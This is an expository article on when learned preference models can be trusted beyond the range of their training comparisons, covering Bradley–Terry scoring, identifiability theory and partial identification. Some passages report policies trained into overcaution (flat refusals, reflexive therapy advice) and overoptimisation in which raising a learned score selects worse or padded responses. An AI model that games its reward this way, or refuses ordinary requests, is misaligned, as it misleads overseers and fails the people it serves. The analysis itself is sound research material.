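# When a preference model can be trusted beyond the range of its training comparisons

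## Preference models and the range of their training comparisons

A preference model is a machine-learning model that learns to score behaviour from judgements that one example is better than another. Many papers call it a reward model. Most preference models today score the responses of language models, but they can also score a robot's movements or a program's play in a video game. They are useful where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. For example, nearly all readers can pick the clearer of two explanations, though few could define what makes an explanation clear. After training, the model can score millions of responses that no person will read.

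A preference model may have to score responses that are better than any the judges compared. Developers often intend this, because they train language models to raise the score in the hope of getting better responses than the ones they started with. The preference model then has to score excellent essays, for example, based on judgements between mediocre ones. How much those judgements reveal about excellent essays depends partly on logic and partly on assumptions that cannot be tested using the comparisons alone.

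### From comparisons to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its early data. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. They also rated the strength of each preference. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, as comparisons that record only which response the worker chose.

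The labels reflect the limits of the people who gave them. When the researchers vetted their workforce, about 20 prolific workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. These workers were not expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Other developers let judges declare a tie, or ask for a thumbs up or down on a single response. Most still reduce the results to a chosen and a rejected response, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback. Some pairs need no judge. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is chosen over an incorrect one. If the instruction is to write in lower case, a few lines of code can check which response obeys it, and that response is chosen over one that doesn't.

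To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number, r, at the end of each response. They then need a rule that links these numbers to the judges' choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives a formula in the difference between scores:

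Δ = r(A) − r(B)

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This S-shaped function of Δ is the logistic function. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives two one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Answer A is that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and answer B is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose a preference model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73%. If A's score were 4, the difference would be 2 and the prediction would be 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give 73% again, because the formula depends only on the difference.

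Training adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the judge picked A, the loss is 0.31 when A scores 1 higher than B and 0.13 when it scores 2 higher. If the judge picked B, the loss is 1.31 when A scores 1 higher. Training on a single comparison therefore always raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, by less as Δ grows, while conflicting comparisons have the opposite effect. If judges choose A 73% of the time, these effects balance when A scores 1 higher. Score differences therefore measure agreement among judges, and a difference of 1 means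 that about three in four would prefer the higher-scoring response.

### Ranking outputs and training a policy

The simplest use of the scores is to rank responses. A developer has a language model write several responses to the same request and keeps the one with the highest score. People call this best-of-N sampling or rejection sampling, and it does not change the language model. Bai and colleagues most often generated 16 responses per request.

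The other main use, reinforcement learning, does change the policy. A policy is the rule or model that produces the behaviour, here the language model with its particular probabilities of writing one response or another. The policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, the policy can come to write things that it would almost never have written at the start.

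Developers usually charge the policy for moving away. The charge depends on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, normally the same model before this training. For each output of the trained policy, one asks how many times likelier that output is now than it was under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages over outputs. The result is zero if the two policies behave alike. A policy that confined itself to the best sixteenth of what the reference would have written, in unchanged proportions, would have a KL divergence of log 16, or about 2.8. The quantity that training maximises is then

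score − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the price of moving. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the charge came to less than a tenth of a point of score, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary.

### Four ways to leave the training range

The training range consists of the behaviours, combinations of features and levels of quality that the comparisons cover. Statisticians have a formal version of this idea, the support of the data, which includes everything that has some chance, however small, of appearing in it. The formal version matters for proofs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, ideal training recovers the right probabilities for the pairs that the data source compares. This guarantee does not extend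 to other pairs. In practice the support is too broad, because a language model that picks its words at random gives almost any text a tiny probability. A response can therefore lie within the support and still resemble nothing in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

Suppose a preference model is trained only on comparisons between summaries of news articles. Each summary gets two to six of its article's ten main facts right, and the better-written summaries tend to be more accurate. New inputs can differ from this training data in several ways.

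A preference model may have to score a new item of familiar quality, such as a summary of yesterday's news that gets four facts right. This is the mildest departure from its training comparisons, and ordinary machine learning works well here when the new items come from the same source as the old. When the source changes, accuracy falls. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple preference models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from a strong existing preference model. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy, and training on Anthropic's data gave 74.0%. They attribute part of the difference to subject matter, since Anthropic's comparisons lean towards safety and UltraFeedback's towards general requests. The datasets also differ in how good their responses are, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure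 the effect of novelty alone.

A summary with nine correct facts is better on a feature that already varies in the training comparisons. They contain plenty of evidence that more correct facts are better, but none from summaries with more than six. A preference model's accuracy does tend to fall as responses improve. Bai and colleagues collected three batches of comparisons from successively better language models, and their final preference model ordered 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out pairs correctly. That model had trained on all three batches, though, so the decline doesn't prove that it failed to extrapolate. Two good responses are usually closer in quality than two random ones, and that alone makes them harder to tell apart.

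A preference model may also meet a new combination of familiar traits, such as a beautifully written summary with only two facts right. If good writing and accuracy always rose together in training, the model could have learned to reward either. *RightDiff* (2026) describes how the benchmark RM-Bench tests for this by pairing a stronger response that contains a deliberately planted error with a weaker one that has more surface polish. Anthropic's preference models failed badly on a similar case, which compared two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent account with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The models scored the fluent response much higher. Researchers had written it by hand, whereas every response in the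 training comparisons came from a language model, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the high score.

Finally, a summary might point out that the article's central statistic contradicts the study it cites. If no summary in the comparisons did this, the preference model's score for this feature comes from the language model's earlier training or from chance. Anthropic met a similar case. Its workers chose the *more* harmful response at each turn, so the conversations grew more harmful, and the data held little guidance on sophisticated replies to dangerous requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. A flat refusal was enough to score very well. At one stage, many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure.

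A policy under training can leave the range in all of these ways at once, and training moves it toward high scores whether or not any comparison supports them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats exploiting a learned score as a case of distribution shift, in which a model is used on data unlike its training data.

### Order, gaps and optimisation

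Trusting a preference model on behaviour better than any in its training comparisons can mean trusting it to rank two such behaviours correctly, trusting the size of the gap between their scores, or trusting that a policy trained to raise the score will actually improve. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Most benchmarks measure whether a preference model ranks responses in the right order. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models agree with the labels on 94% of pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test, and on 84% in its successor. These scores depend heavily on the choice of pairs. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 models on responses that differ in style but not in correctness. The best model ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly and picked the best of several responses only 49.27% of the time.

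Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the gaps between them. Bai and colleagues checked the gaps by comparing predicted with actual rates of agreement. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did very well. When the Bradley–Terry formula gave 73%, the higher-scored response won about that often. But they vouched for this only within the range of scores they had checked, and found significant failures at much higher scores. A preference model can also give different scores to equivalent answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one that scored "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" 0.25 apart, although both answers are correct and mean the same thing. By the same formula, that gap amounts to a 56% preference. Best-of-N sampling on a single request uses only the order of the scores, so a wrong gap does no harm there unless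 it reverses a pair. Reinforcement learning uses the gaps themselves, since they determine how much movement away from the reference policy a gain in score justifies.

A preference model can order most pairs of responses correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation. In a toy case, a request has 100 possible responses, with true qualities from 1 to 100. The model scores every response at its true quality except the worst, a piece of confident nonsense, which it scores at 101. It therefore orders 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs correctly, or 98%. But if some of the responses are drawn at random, without repeats, and the one with the highest score is kept, that will be the worst response whenever it is among those drawn.

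| Responses drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| 16 | 96.1 | 80.1 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 101.0 | 1.0 |

Light selection helps a great deal. With 50 draws, the nonsense response turns up half the time, which cancels the whole gain. With all 100, the worst response is selected every time, although the average score has risen at every step. Overoptimisation is the term for further gains in score that come with falling true quality. An accuracy figure counts all pairs equally, but the result of hard optimisation depends on the highest-scoring responses, and here the model's one mistake is at the very top.

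Real preference models show a milder form of the same disconnection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the accuracy of several preference models with the improvement in the policies trained with each. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with improvement. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement considerably better, which suggests that the choice of examples used to measure accuracy matters a good deal.

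### When the judges fall behind

A developer can widen a narrow range by collecting comparisons between better responses. Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their improved policies, then retrained on the new data. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model had learned from a mix of older and newer data. As long as people can still tell which of two improved responses is better, a developer can keep extending the range upwards and needs to extrapolate less.

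That condition is becoming harder to meet. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 designed machine-learning experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts recruited for each task. Those tasks had measurable results, but many others do not. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether, for instance, health advice is clinically appropriate.

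Specialists' ability to judge is limited too. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers assessed research proposals, and their preferences agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Judging is usually easier than doing, so people may still be able to compare an AI system's answers on a task it does better than they do. When they can't, new comparisons no longer reliably extend the range, and a developer who still wants to score the better behaviour has to extrapolate from the comparisons that people could make.

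## What comparisons determine where data exist

Even within its training range, a preference model can be wrong for two reasons. The first is too little data. Twenty comparisons between two responses give only a rough estimate of how often judges prefer one of them, while 2,000 give a good one. The second is data of a kind that cannot answer the question, however much of it there is. If every judge always prefers A to B, a million more comparisons between the two will not show whether A is slightly better or far better. Statisticians say that the size of the gap is not identified. The scorings that would still fit after unlimited data of the same kind form the identified set. Narrowing that set requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

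### Ambiguity that does no harm

Sometimes there is no need to narrow the set of reward functions that fit the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to tell when. In its setting, an agent moves between the states of an environment, and a reward function R assigns a number to each step. A trajectory is a full sequence of steps, and a fragment is any finite stretch of one. The return G is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or fragment, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of the discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

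They treat a source of data as a function f, which turns the true reward function into the data that would result from unlimited sampling. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no learning algorithm can tell R₁ from R₂ using those data, so f sorts all reward functions into groups with indistinguishable members. The intended use is a function too, g, which might turn a reward function into the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

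f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions, so that all members of a group give the same answer. For example, adding 10 to the score of every response to one request changes no comparison between those responses, and it doesn't change which of them is best.

Skalse and colleagues then work out the groups for comparisons between trajectories, made either by a noiseless judge, who always prefers the higher return, or by a noisy judge, who follows the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the returns are the scores, and a known constant sets how reliably the judge notices a difference. The results in the table are for unlimited comparisons of every pair of trajectories.

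| Comparisons | What they leave open about R |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between possible fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy, between possible trajectories from a starting state | Only the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping with equal starting potentials |
| Noiseless, between possible fragments | The rewards of impossible steps and the overall scale; in some environments, also any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero, but never more |
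| Noiseless, between possible trajectories from a starting state | The rewards of unreachable steps, shaping with equal starting potentials, the overall scale, and possibly more |
| Noiseless, between lotteries over such trajectories | Only the rewards of unreachable steps, shaping with equal starting potentials, and the overall scale |

Shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains reward for reaching a high-potential state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. Shaping also leaves the best policies unchanged, as does changing the reward for an unreachable step, since no policy can take it. Both kinds of noisy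 comparison therefore contain enough information to find the best policy in the same environment, but noiseless comparisons between fragments do not always.

### Gaps and the mistakes that reveal them

A noiseless judge's comparisons can fail to determine the best policy, as a gamble from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows. An agent can choose a safe reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 11 half the time and −10 the other half. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the best policy takes it. If winning yielded 9 instead, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the best policy would play safe. A noiseless judge who sees only outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the data are identical even though the best policies are opposite. A judge who compared the gamble itself with the safe option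 would reveal which policy is best, which is why comparisons between lotteries leave so little about the reward undetermined.

Mistakes can settle it too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges err more often when two options are close, so the rate of agreement p measures the gap:

Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

Comparisons from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes are in this sense more informative than comparisons from a perfect judge. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

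Large score gaps take many comparisons to measure because judges rarely prefer the lower-scoring response. If A's score is 5 higher than B's, the formula predicts that judges prefer B about once in 150 comparisons. If it is 7 higher, they prefer B about once in 1,100. The chance that judges prefer A in all of the first 100 comparisons is 51% for a gap of 5 and 91% for a gap of 7. Measuring a gap of 5 takes about 30 times as many comparisons as measuring a gap of 1 to the same precision, and a gap of 7 takes over 200 times as many. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the data requirements in this kind of theory can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. With two intermediate responses evenly spaced across a gap of 7, a developer can add up three smaller gaps and needs only about a tenth as many comparisons.

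Estimates of large gaps are also sensitive to small errors in the noise model. Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model but click the wrong button 1% of the time. Agreement falls to 98.3% for the gap of 5 and 98.9% for the gap of 7, which the formula converts into gaps of 4.1 and 4.5. The difference between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.4, and collecting more data would only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values.

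Some wrong noise models can be detected from the comparisons, but others cannot. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and judges err 10% of the time whatever the gap, they will prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 90% of the time each. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit this, because the first two rates imply 98.8% for the third. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a judge's log-odds are the gap times a level of attention, plus a default leaning towards one response. With attention at 1, a 73% preference could come from a gap of 1 with no leaning, or from a gap of −1 with a leaning of 2 towards the worse response, perhaps because it is longer. If the leanings can differ freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits any set of choice probabilities. Allowing that much freedom is extreme, and restricting the leanings (to a fixed bonus for length, say) would recover some information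 about the rewards, but the comparisons alone cannot show which restriction is right.

A different kind of data can sometimes replace such an assumption. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the spread of opinion vary between responses, which means that comparisons cannot determine both the average score and the spread. Absolute judgements of how often a response meets each of two fixed standards determine both for the responses that the data cover.

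### Trade-offs between requests

Training a language model involves no explicit gambles, but how much better one response is than another matters whenever a policy cannot improve on every request at once. Ordinal data record only which of two responses is better, while cardinal data also record by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always choose the best available model from ordinal data.

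The counterexample needs only two models and two requests. Suppose one request is for medical advice and the other for a short letter. Model 1 gives sound advice but misspells a word in the letter. Model 2 spells everything correctly but gives dangerous advice. If the developer values the sound advice at 100 and the correct spelling at 0.2, model 1 is better by 99.8. If the values were swapped, model 2 would be better by the same amount. The ordinal labels are the same in both cases, with model 1 preferred on the advice and model 2 on the letter. An algorithm that receives only these labels must choose the same model in both cases, so it chooses the worse model in one of them, however many times the comparisons are repeated.

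Some of this ambiguity is harmless in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two scorings rank all language models identically if and only if they differ by a single positive scale factor, shared by all requests, and a separate offset for each request. Ordinal labels also leave the scale of each request undetermined, which can change how models rank. This would do no harm if a model could give the best response to every request. For example, a third model with sound advice and correct spelling would win under either set of values.

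The Bradley–Terry model uses disagreement among judges to estimate how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that judges would be nearly unanimous in preferring both better spelling and better medical advice, so their choices would make the two improvements look equally important. They add that most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which gives no rate of agreement. A preference model can estimate that rate by pooling similar pairs, but the estimate then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

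In one study, labellers gave over 25,000 judgements of what they would pay to replace one response with another. In one experiment, labellers also chose between pairs of models that differed on only three requests. Over 401 cases, an algorithm that used the payment amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for one that used only the choices between responses. The choices alone were usually enough, but in the 48 cases where the two algorithms disagreed, the one that used payment amounts was right 92% of the time.

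### Comparing pieces of a task

Judges often see only segments of a long task. Researchers usually assume that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues show that such choices can fail to identify the best policy even when this assumption is correct. One example is a gamble, where the failure depends on noiseless judgements.

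Noise doesn't help when a task can end early or late. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward for every step rises by 2, the agent gains 1 point per step, and the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. But if judges only compare segments of equal length, this change raises both returns in a comparison by the same amount, so every choice probability stays the same. Even unlimited data isn't enough to distinguish a task of reaching the goal from one of avoiding it. Knox and colleagues found that the standard method performed catastrophically in tasks like this unless they added a correction.

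Their result is compatible with the top row of the table, where noisy comparisons between fragments leave almost nothing open, because Skalse and colleagues allow the fragments to differ in length. A judge can then compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and the choice probability gives the reward for that step directly. Whether a reward is identified can therefore depend on how a developer cuts up the recordings.

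In the remaining case, each segment is one step long. This is usual for language models, where a whole response counts as a single step. A one-step return contains no later rewards, so the discount can't be inferred from comparisons. This doesn't matter if the task ends with the response, but it could in a long conversation, where the discount determines how to weigh a helpful answer now against a better outcome ten turns later.

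Knox and colleagues propose that judges' choices follow regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. They prove that such choices identify the best policies, with or without noise. The proposal assumes that judges can recognise the best decisions, and Knox and colleagues say this assumption will hold less well where judges lack expertise.

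### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

While these results describe what ideal data could reveal, Pukdee and colleagues study what ordinary Bradley–Terry training extracts from the comparisons a developer actually has. They show that, with unlimited data, the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors. Each error is the KL divergence between the judges' true choice probabilities for a pair and the model's predicted ones, and the weight is how often that pair appears. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, training can bring every error to zero. But a pair that the data source never produces has a weight of zero, so the loss is the same whatever the model predicts for it. Their guarantee therefore covers only pairs that can appear in the data.

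If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, training finds the scores with the lowest error, weighted by how often each pair appears. A developer who changes those frequencies can therefore change the scores without changing any judge's opinion. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when it didn't. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly when someone has produced the winning response by editing the losing one.

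With limited data, they find that accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true gap between two scores. A model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so wide margins tolerate more error. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs would expose a mistake that matters on the test responses. For two scorings f and g, one calculates

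(average squared difference between f's gaps and g's gaps on training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses)

and connectivity is the lowest value that any two scorings in the model's class can produce. A value of zero means, roughly, that two scorings could agree on every training pair and still disagree about the test responses.

Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities for each of the four training datasets in their UltraFeedback test.

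| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but still gives better accuracy than the two datasets that emphasise safety, apparently because its pairs constrain the test responses better. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but a much larger margin, and gives the best accuracy. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets. Synthetic tests give better evidence because the researchers could vary the losing responses while holding the true scores fixed. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when the losing responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all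 very good, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

### Groups that nobody compares

Connectivity is zero when a dataset compares poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, an example that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses. If judges prefer poem A to poem B 73% of the time and program C to program D 88% of the time, scores of 1 and 0 for the poems and 2 and 0 for the programs fit perfectly. With the same poem scores, program scores of 102 and 100 or −98 and −100 fit just as well. The offset between the groups is arbitrary, so the best program may score above or below the worst poem.

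Within a connected group, comparisons determine the score gap even between items that were never compared directly. If judges have compared A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Comparisons between one poem and one program would also fix the offset between the two groups, provided each sometimes wins. If the program won every time, the best-fitting offset would be infinite. That would reflect too little data, since under the Bradley–Terry model the poem would eventually win. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a 1957 proof by Ford that unique, finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. With no comparisons between the groups, the offset is not identified at all.

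*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that scores can be identified across groups even when no comparisons connect the groups, under the assumption that scores are a linear function of features the groups share. For example, if clarity added the same amount to a poem's score as to a program's, comparisons between poems would provide information about the scores of programs.

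Preference data for language models usually consist of many unconnected groups, because judges compare responses to the same request. The comparisons therefore do not determine the offsets between the groups' scores. These offsets do no harm when a developer uses the scores only to choose between responses to one request, but they do when the developer uses them to find the requests that a policy handles worst. An offset would also do harm if weak and strong responses to the same request formed separate groups, because it would then determine which group a policy learns to produce.

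The positive theorems avoid this problem by assuming comparisons that cover all the relevant behaviour. Skalse and colleagues assume exact choice probabilities for every pair of possible trajectories or fragments. Knox and colleagues assume that every pair of segments appears infinitely often. Whitfill and Slocum prove that payments lead to the best available model, but only with enough data to cover every request and every response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that comparisons identify reward differences "only on the covered comparison support".

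Comparisons among weak behaviours do not meet this condition. Given enough data and a correct noise model, they can determine the differences in reward between those behaviours, but the reward for strong behaviour that appears in no comparison can take any value, like the reward for an unreachable step. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those in training. The learned rewards then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some scorings over others that fit the data equally well.

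## Which conclusions every compatible scoring shares

Training selects one scoring from the many that fit the comparisons. A more cautious developer could state their assumptions, find every scoring that satisfies them and fits the data, and trust only the conclusions that all of those scorings share. This approach is called partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski has worked on it for more than thirty years. A compatible scoring is any scoring, within a stated class, that reproduces all the observed comparisons. A comparison that nobody has made is settled if every compatible scoring agrees on it.

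### Starting from the data alone

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, recommends first asking what can be learned from the data without any assumptions, then what each assumption adds. The order matters because stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*.

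Suppose judges prefer response B to A and response C to B, and the scores are otherwise unrestricted. Any scoring that puts C above B and B above A also puts C above A, so the judges don't need to compare C with A. But if a response S appears in no comparison, its score can take any value, however many weak responses the judges compare. Some compatible scorings therefore put S above C, and others put it below A.

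A restriction on the scoring as a whole, such as a rule that scores are linear in certain features, can support conclusions beyond the training range. Assuming that similar responses get similar scores doesn't help. Manski points out that a smoothness assumption of this kind doesn't specify how near is near enough, so it gives no information at any fixed distance from the data. A restriction that links scores outside the training range to scores inside it is an extrapolation assumption. The training comparisons can show that it is false inside the range but never outside, because scorings that agree on all the data may still differ outside it. According to Manski, the only ways to choose between such scorings are to judge which is more plausible or to collect new data where they disagree.

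In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". He also criticizes the common practice of choosing one hypothesis, usually the simplest, from those that fit the data, and says he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more often true. Training a preference model is a version of this practice in which the learning algorithm chooses the hypothesis.

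Many philosophers disagree with Manski and see no reason to believe as little as possible. Their objection has some force here, since preference models predict judges' choices on new pairs from familiar sources, which would be a strange coincidence if the algorithm's choice of scoring were arbitrary. But that success is evidence only about the training range. Manski replies that one can decide without accepting any single hypothesis, by applying a rule for choosing under uncertainty to the whole set of compatible hypotheses.

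### Necessary and possible preference

Researchers who help people choose between options with several good and bad points developed the same idea separately, under the name robust ordinal regression. The person compares a few options, and the analyst looks for value functions that reproduce those choices. There are usually many. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, define two relations over the whole set:

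- X is *necessarily* preferred to Y if X is at least as good as Y under every compatible value function.
- X is *possibly* preferred to Y if X is at least as good as Y under at least one.

If X is not necessarily preferred to Y, some compatible function scores Y higher, so Y is possibly preferred to X. A comparison is unsettled when neither option is necessarily preferred to the other.

There are infinitely many compatible functions, but a linear program can check a conclusion against all of them without listing them. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve very large ones. To test whether X is necessarily preferred to Y, the analyst searches for a compatible scoring that ranks Y above X. The program maximizes ε under the constraints that every observed winner outscores its loser by at least ε and that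 Y outscores X by at least ε. (The weights need a fixed limit, because doubling them all would double ε.) If the largest ε is positive, such a scoring exists. If it is zero or negative, or if no scoring meets the constraints, none exists and X is necessarily preferred.

To test whether X is possibly preferred to Y, the program requires X to score at least as high as Y and checks whether ε can still be positive. Without any requirement on X and Y, the program tests whether any compatible scoring exists. If none does, the comparisons contradict the assumed class of scorings.

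### The exact rule for linear scores

Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features:

r(X) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = w·X

For each observed comparison, let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. The weights are compatible if w·d is positive for every such difference. As long as some compatible weights exist, X is necessarily at least as good as Y if and only if

X − Y = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₘdₘ, with no λ below zero.

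If X − Y has this form, then the score gap w·(X − Y) is a sum of the observed gaps, each multiplied by a non-negative number, so it can't be negative either. The converse uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result in linear optimisation. The non-negative combinations of the differences form a cone. By the lemma, if X − Y lies outside this cone, some weights score every observed winner at least as high as its loser but score X below Y. Those weights might tie some observed pairs, but a small enough shift towards any compatible weights breaks the ties and keeps X below Y.

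Suppose the three responses have two features, correctness and length, in arbitrary units. A is (1, 1), B is (2, 3) and C is (3, 4). The observed differences are B − A = (1, 2) and C − B = (1, 1). Three new responses are far more correct than any of these.

| New response | Correctness, length | Difference from C | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (10, 12) | (7, 8) | Settled: S is better |
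| T | (10, 4) | (7, 0) | Unsettled |
| S with padding | (10, 30) | (7, 26) | Unsettled |

S must beat C because (7, 8) = 1 × (1, 2) + 6 × (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, S's lead over C equals B's lead over A plus six times C's lead over B, both of which are positive. The linear program gives the same result, since adding its constraints in these proportions yields 0 ≥ 8ε, so ε cannot be positive.

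The comparisons don't settle whether T beats C, even though T is as correct as S and as short as C, and most people would expect it to win easily. The only way to make (7, 0) from the two differences is −7 × (1, 2) + 14 × (1, 1), and the rule forbids negative multipliers. Two scorings that fit the judges' choices rank T and C differently. Weights of (1, 0) count only correctness and put T 7 points above C. Weights of (−1, 2) penalise correctness and reward length, which puts B 3 points above A and C 1 point above B, but T 7 points below C. Correctness never rose without length in the comparisons, so a judge who cares only about length would have made the same choices.

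Padding S to a length of 30 is risky for the same reason. Weights of (1, 1) fit the comparisons and put the padded version 18 points above the original. Weights of (5, −2) also fit, with B ahead of A by 1 and C ahead of B by 3, but they put the padded version 36 points below the original and 17 below C.

More generally, a response is settled as better than C if it gains correctness and its gain in length is between one and two times its gain in correctness. With a correctness of 10, any length from 11 to 18 qualifies. Whether the comparison is settled depends on the direction of the change from C, not its size. S is settled as better than C even though it is far outside the training range, while a response at (3, 5), which only adds one unit of length to C, is unsettled.

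An option's features may be uncertain. Corrente and Greco's paper with Słowiński allows them to be ranges, and in the strongest version of necessary preference, X must beat Y even when X has its worst values and Y has its best. Here, a response of length 12 is certain to beat C if we know its correctness is between 7 and 11. If we know only that its correctness is between 5 and 11, the comparison is unsettled.

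The judges may also differ from one another. *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (Manski, 2007) applies the same reasoning to a population. The share of people who make each observed choice limits how common each type of preference can be, and this limits how the population could choose between options it has never been offered. One application in the paper assumes that each person's utility is linear in the options' features.

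### What one more assumption can settle

Nearly everyone would accept that being more correct never lowers a response's score. This assumption rules out negative weights on correctness, including (−1, 2). Under the rule, it adds (1, 0) to the list of differences, as though a judge had preferred the more correct of two equally long responses. T − C is 7 × (1, 0), so T now certainly beats C. The question about padding remains unsettled, because the weights (5, −2), which penalise padding so heavily, also reward correctness and are therefore still allowed.

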